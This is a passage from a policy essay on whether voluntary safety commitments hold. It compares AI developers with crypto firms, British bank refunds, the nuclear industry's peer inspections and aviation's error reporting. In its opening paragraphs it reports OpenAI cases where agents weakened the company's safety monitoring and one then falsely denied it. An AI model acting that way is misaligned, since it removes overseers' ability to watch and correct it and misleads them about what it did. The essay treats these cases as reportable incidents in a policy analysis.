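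California's definition does include one type of incident that need not hurt anyone. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behavior shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. On October 20, OpenAI described two cases that come close. Its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News, OpenAI said this might be "benign" persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Whether the law required a report could depend on whether the benign explanation was right, and OpenAI would be the first to judge that.

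OpenAI published these cases itself, and Fortune reported that by mid-October it had disclosed 19 others, most of them from May or June. No other leading developer is known to have published a comparable list. This voluntary disclosure appears to go beyond what the state laws require, and a badly designed law could discourage it. If every published case invited a lawsuit, a cautious company would publish fewer. Aviation regulators have dealt with this problem by protecting people who promptly report their own mistakes, and AI laws could do the same while punishing concealment.

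### Preparing the ground or delaying the law

People who favor voluntary rules say these rules prepare the ground for law, and the British case supports this. The compulsory rules kept the code's basic rule that the bank pays unless the customer was careless, and most large banks already had staff and systems for handling claims. Five years of experience had also shown the regulator that some banks would never sign the code and that receiving banks had no reason to care.

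Japan's 2026 law moved rules from the crypto association's handbook into statute. The AI laws similarly grew out of the companies' own frameworks. Legislators would have had trouble writing SB 53 from scratch, because few of them knew what a test for dangerous capabilities looked like.

Critics reply that voluntary rules give governments an excuse to wait. The consumer group Which? asked the regulator to act on these scams in 2016, eight years before refunds became compulsory. If the law had started in May 2019 and raised refunds by the same £39 million a year, victims would have received about £210 million more by October 2024. This is a rough upper estimate because banks would have needed time to prepare.

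The delay also had a legal cause. The regulator lacked the power to make refunds compulsory until Parliament changed the law in June 2023, and it then took only 16 months to do so. If no code had existed and the refund rate had stayed at 23%, Parliament might have acted sooner, or victims might simply have spent longer with that rate. On balance, the code seems to have been worth having. The argument that voluntary measures delayed legislation is even weaker for stablecoins, because Tether's reports reassured some customers but convinced few regulators, and Congress spent years disagreeing about crypto for other reasons.

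A less obvious problem is that a law may copy the voluntary rules too closely. California and New York required developers to publish their frameworks, which most large developers were already doing, but did not require them to hold back a dangerous model. The British regulator went beyond what banks had agreed to and made the receiving banks pay as well. This was easier because it could show how much money victims were losing and which banks were reimbursing them. AI legislators have no comparable figures, so they have to rely mostly on the companies' own documents.

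The power to collect data would therefore be a useful first step, even for a government that is not ready to regulate AI more strictly. The British regulator required 23 firms to report monthly figures for the evaluation. A similar order to AI developers could cover how often a model crossed a threshold, how long the company delayed its release, and how many safeguards failed in use. If the government also set a date for reviewing those figures, companies would know how long they had to show that their voluntary commitments worked.

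## Industries where self-regulation worked, and limits of the comparison

Self-regulation has a better record in nuclear power and aviation than in crypto. American nuclear operators have inspected one another's plants for more than four decades, and pilots report their own errors so that others can avoid them. Both industries became much safer over that time, although government regulators also watched them closely.

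### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had suffered essentially the same failure eighteen months earlier. A supervisor there worked out the cause in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to other plants, according to Devanney, a critic of US nuclear regulation.

That December, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to it. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, described how its inspections worked:

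1. A team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only.
2. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where it watched operators handle simulated emergencies.
3. INPO graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5.
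4. Once a year, INPO's president revealed every site's grade to the utilities' chief executives in a private room. Anyone whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot.
5. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, looked at the grades and charged better plants lower premiums.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) still grades plants from 1 to 5 but now bases the size of some visits on the plant's performance. In its part of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO explains how it responds when a utility ignores its findings. It goes first to the chief executive, then to the board, and can finally suspend the utility's membership. It must also make sure that the NRC learns of any violation of federal rules that the utility has not reported.

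Leaving INPO would be difficult because the insurer requires its members to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight. By 2011, no utility had tried the second option.

INPO's board consists of utility chief executives, and members' dues fund most of its $110 million budget. The crypto association that FTX joined had a similar structure, but nuclear operators have much stronger reasons to be strict with one another, because a careless utility puts its peers' money at risk. Under a federal law, if an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, every reactor owner must contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor.

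### The test at Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known success involved the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators slept on duty. *Changing Business as Usual* says INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant, but INPO's own chronology describes a smaller role for INPO. The chronology is in a letter to the board of Philadelphia Electric, the plant's owner. The company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC.

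INPO warned the company's top executives about declining performance after an inspection in December 1984. A year later it gave Peach Bottom the lowest grade, then raised it slightly in October 1986. The NRC did not order the shutdown until March 31, 1987, after receiving reports about the sleeping operators. Six General Electric engineers, whom the company had hired to make its operators more professional, had complained to management without success before going to the NRC.

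The plant ran for about 15 months after receiving INPO's worst grade, until whistleblowers and a government order stopped it. People living nearby could not have known the grade because INPO keeps its grades confidential.

INPO had more influence during the recovery. It wrote to the company's directors that a reorganization would achieve little with the same managers in charge, and asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin resigned on February 3, 1988, according to the campaign group TMIA.

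### Evidence that plants became safer

*Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011) reports that a typical American nuclear plant had seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the 1980s and usually none by 2011. Plants' output rose from 63% of capacity to 91%, and radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. Wallace is a former utility executive and may favor the industry, but these are large changes in things that plants routinely measure.

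It is harder to show that INPO caused these improvements. The NRC also became stricter after Three Mile Island and placed at least two resident inspectors at each plant, according to its *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*. Devanney, who thinks INPO is far more effective than the NRC, attributes much of the rise in output during the 1980s to growing demand for electricity. Every nuclear utility joined INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members the way they did for the chemical industry's code.

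INPO has also missed serious problems. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years despite inspections by both INPO and the NRC.

INPO probably made plants safer, because it spread lessons that utilities had previously kept to themselves and put pressure on the worst performers. But the evidence reflects the combined effect of INPO, the NRC and the insurer, so it cannot show what INPO would have achieved alone.

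*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the NRC now plans to inspect plants less, and that its chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified many of its changes by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Nieh calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But by April 2026, only one of nine companies in a government pilot program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for suppliers. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework before knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. If the newcomers stay out and the NRC steps back, some new reactors could get less oversight from both the industry and the government.

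### Why INPO is hard to copy

James Ellis, a former head of INPO, gave a talk at Stanford on why its model works and why other industries cannot replicate it. The slides, Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, list four features of nuclear power that make it unusual. AI developers share few of them:

| Feature | Nuclear utilities | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
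| A crisis that changed the whole industry | Three Mile Island | None on that scale |
| Competition | Limited, because utilities are regional | Direct and worldwide |
| Technology | Essentially identical | Related methods, but new models every few months |
| Trade secrets | Not a concern | Model weights and training methods |

Peer inspection would be harder for AI labs than for nuclear utilities because inspectors would learn valuable secrets. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects reactors with teams that include engineers on loan from other utilities, and the utilities lose little by this. If Google sent an engineer to inspect OpenAI's unreleased model, the engineer would learn things worth billions of dollars to Google. An AI version of INPO would need permanent inspectors who could not soon go to work for a competitor, and they would lack some of the current expertise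 that makes INPO's teams effective.

The oil industry had similar worries about secrets. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the national commission recommended a safety institute modelled partly on INPO. It insisted that the institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbied for the industry and had opposed stronger safety rules. In 2011, the industry created its Center for Offshore Safety within the American Petroleum Institute.

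*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) is more hopeful about applying these lessons to AI. It argues that industry consortia were key to improving safety in nuclear power and aviation, and that AI consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum could also use companies' expertise well. It makes recommendations for national regulators as well as consortia, which fits the history of both industries. The argument is most convincing for sharing lessons from failures, since a company can often describe what went wrong without revealing how it trained its model.

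### How aviation learns from mistakes

An American pilot who makes a mistake can report it to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates pilots. NASA protects the pilot's identity and cannot punish anyone. A pilot who files promptly also gets limited immunity for an unintentional violation, according to CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, written by a pilot. The reports cover near misses and small failures that would otherwise leave no public trace.

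Airlines also worked with the FAA through the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which looked for the main causes of fatal accidents and chose measures to prevent them. Airlines invested in these measures voluntarily, but the goal came from the government. In 1997, two official commissions had called for an 80% cut in the accident rate within ten years, according to GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency.

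The risk of dying on a commercial flight in the United States fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. NHTSA (2016), the road safety agency, credits the work of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", so the team was responsible for only part of the improvement. The program is voluntary, but FAA inspectors ask airlines whether they have considered the risks that the team identified, and may watch an airline more closely if it has not, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*.

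The airline team can be compared roughly with its sister group for private flying. The rate of fatal airline accidents fell by 74% under the airline team, while the rate in private flying did not improve significantly, according to Flying's *Have FAA/Industry Safety Efforts Worked?*. Airlines also have professional crews and better equipment, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having fewer members. But a committee can persuade a few dozen airlines to adopt a measure much more easily than it can persuade hundreds of thousands of pilots.

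Gizmodo's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) suggests creating a team for AI similar to the airline team. It could start with the cases OpenAI has already published in which agents evaded their controls. Its job would be harder than the airline team's, because crash investigators can usually agree on why a plane crashed, while OpenAI could not fully explain why its agents weakened their monitoring.

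### Crypto firms that paid

Some crypto companies also kept expensive promises. After the $1.5 billion theft from Bybit in February 2025, its chief executive, Ben Zhou, promised within hours that the exchange would cover the loss and keep withdrawals open. Customers made more than 350,000 withdrawal requests in about half a day, and Bybit paid out over $4 billion within days. It replaced the stolen ether within three days through loans, purchases and large deposits. A competitor, Bitget, lent it 40,000 ether, about a tenth of the amount stolen, without interest or collateral.

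Bybit kept paying withdrawals when it had the most reason to delay them, but it also had a commercial reason to pay. It would have lost its business if it had closed withdrawals, and that business was probably worth much more than the stolen ether. FTX could not make the same choice in November 2022 because it had already spent its customers' money.

Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, had $3.3 billion, about 8% of its reserves, at Silicon Valley Bank when the bank failed in March 2023. Circle disclosed the amount, and USDC fell to about 87 cents. Circle promised to cover any shortfall from its own resources, but the US government guaranteed the bank's deposits the next day. Over the following three working days, Circle redeemed $3.8 billion of tokens at full value. It kept its promise to redeem tokens but never had to show that it could cover the loss.

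LedgerX, FTX's derivatives affiliate, was solvent, but it is weaker evidence for voluntary promises because it had to follow the CFTC's rules. The futures industry had strengthened its protections after two brokers failed in the previous decade, and now confirms bank balances electronically every day, according to FIA.

### What a list of collapses leaves out

Bybit and Circle get less attention than FTX because their customers did not lose their savings. This creates selection bias, because the cases people study differ from the ones they leave out. Suppose 100 exchanges promise not to use customers' money and 90 keep their word. Five of the ten that break the promise collapse, and five of the 90 that keep it collapse for other reasons. Someone who studied only the ten collapses would find that half of those exchanges broke the promise, when only a tenth of all exchanges did.

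A study that begins with every exchange avoids this problem. In 2013, the computer scientists Tyler Moore and Nicolas Christin tracked 40 early bitcoin exchanges and found that 18 had closed. Of the 11 closed exchanges for which they found evidence about repayment, six said they had repaid their customers and five had not. Some of those six claims may be false, and the exchanges were tiny by later standards, but customers did not always lose their money when an exchange closed.

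Survivorship bias can also make an industry look better than it is. Tether survived, and the public might never have learned how often its reserves fell short if regulators had not investigated. Today's leading AI developers have also survived, but without a similar investigation, their survival is weak evidence that they keep their promises.

People study INPO because it worked, so it is also a selected case. *Changing Business as Usual* describes two voluntary schemes that went badly. From 2004, the SEC let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. Its chairman ended the program in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities persuaded the government to rely on their voluntary plan for toxic coal ash. In 2008, a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

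Selection bias affects estimates of how often promises fail more than explanations of how a particular promise failed, such as the missing check on Alameda's bank accounts. Comparisons within the same company are also more reliable. For example, FTX Japan's customers recovered their tokens while most other FTX customers waited, although the same people controlled both businesses.

### Fraud and gradual drift

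FTX's managers lied from the beginning. AI developers may be more likely to make a promise sincerely and then weaken it in small steps, each with a plausible reason. This difference makes voluntary AI commitments more likely to hold, because many employees want to keep them and will object when managers break them. INPO's advice and peer pressure also work better on companies that want to improve.

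BP's record shows how a company can miss its own safety goal without planning to. Its stated goal was no accidents, and it reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% between 1999 and 2009. But it focused more on workers' everyday injuries than on the equipment and procedures that prevent explosions. It also set targets to cut costs by 25% in 1999 and again in 2005. A former BP engineer told the national commission that nobody ever asked staff to cut corners, but that "it often ends up like that". An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, and 11 people died on the Deepwater Horizon five years later.

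An AI developer could drift in the same way. It might get better each year at stopping its chatbot from giving offensive answers, which it can easily count, while falling behind on protecting its model weights.

### Failures that stay hidden

A crypto company that lacks the money it owes will eventually fail to pay someone, but an unsafe AI model may work well for years without any loss to the developer that skipped a safeguard. AI commitments are therefore less likely to hold, because managers who neglect them see no bad result and may conclude that the safeguard was unnecessary.

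Nuclear power has the same problem. A plant can be badly run for years without a meltdown, so INPO counts smaller events. At seven emergency shutdowns per plant per year, 100 plants would produce 700 a year, enough to see which plants were getting worse. INPO still tracks events that could lead to something serious, and the industry has beaten its annual targets for reducing them every year since 2020, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with an INPO executive.

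AI developers could count safeguards that failed in use, or attempts to disable monitoring. Engineers know how an emergency shutdown strains a reactor, but nobody yet knows which small AI failures are most likely to lead to a catastrophe. A developer could therefore reduce the events it counts without reducing the main danger.

### Harm to people outside the company

Many of the people AI could harm aren't the developer's customers, so unlike customers of a crypto exchange, they can't take their business elsewhere. This makes commitments to protect them less likely to hold. Suppose a $100 million safeguard would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, but the developer would bear only 5% of that harm through lawsuits and lost business. The safeguard would save the developer only $50 million, so the developer would lose $50 million by adopting it, even though the total benefit would far exceed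 the cost.

The gap could be even larger for measures that help society recover from an accident. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies spend too little on these measures because they would bear the costs while the benefits are spread widely. Developers' policies focus on preventing harm and neglect how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed.

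Nuclear accidents also harm outsiders, but the shared liability system makes operators pay part of the cost. AI developers have no equivalent system. If they had to contribute to a common fund after any one of them caused a disaster, each would have a financial reason to ask how carefully the others were working.

### A few leading developers

Crypto had hundreds of exchanges, and a new one could open with little money. Only a few companies can train the most capable AI models, and their chief executives are a much smaller group than the 26 who heard INPO's grades. A small group can more easily agree on a standard and notice when someone ignores it, so AI commitments are more likely to hold.

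But those executives would be direct competitors, unlike most of the utilities' chiefs. RAND compared seven American systems for enforcing security standards and found that competitive pressure raises doubts about whether self-regulation is enough to secure advanced AI. The executives may also worry about companies outside the group. INPO had every American nuclear utility as a member for decades and is now struggling to recruit startups that have never run a reactor. AI developers would probably face that problem much sooner, because a new competitor can train a model in months, while a new reactor usually takes years to build.
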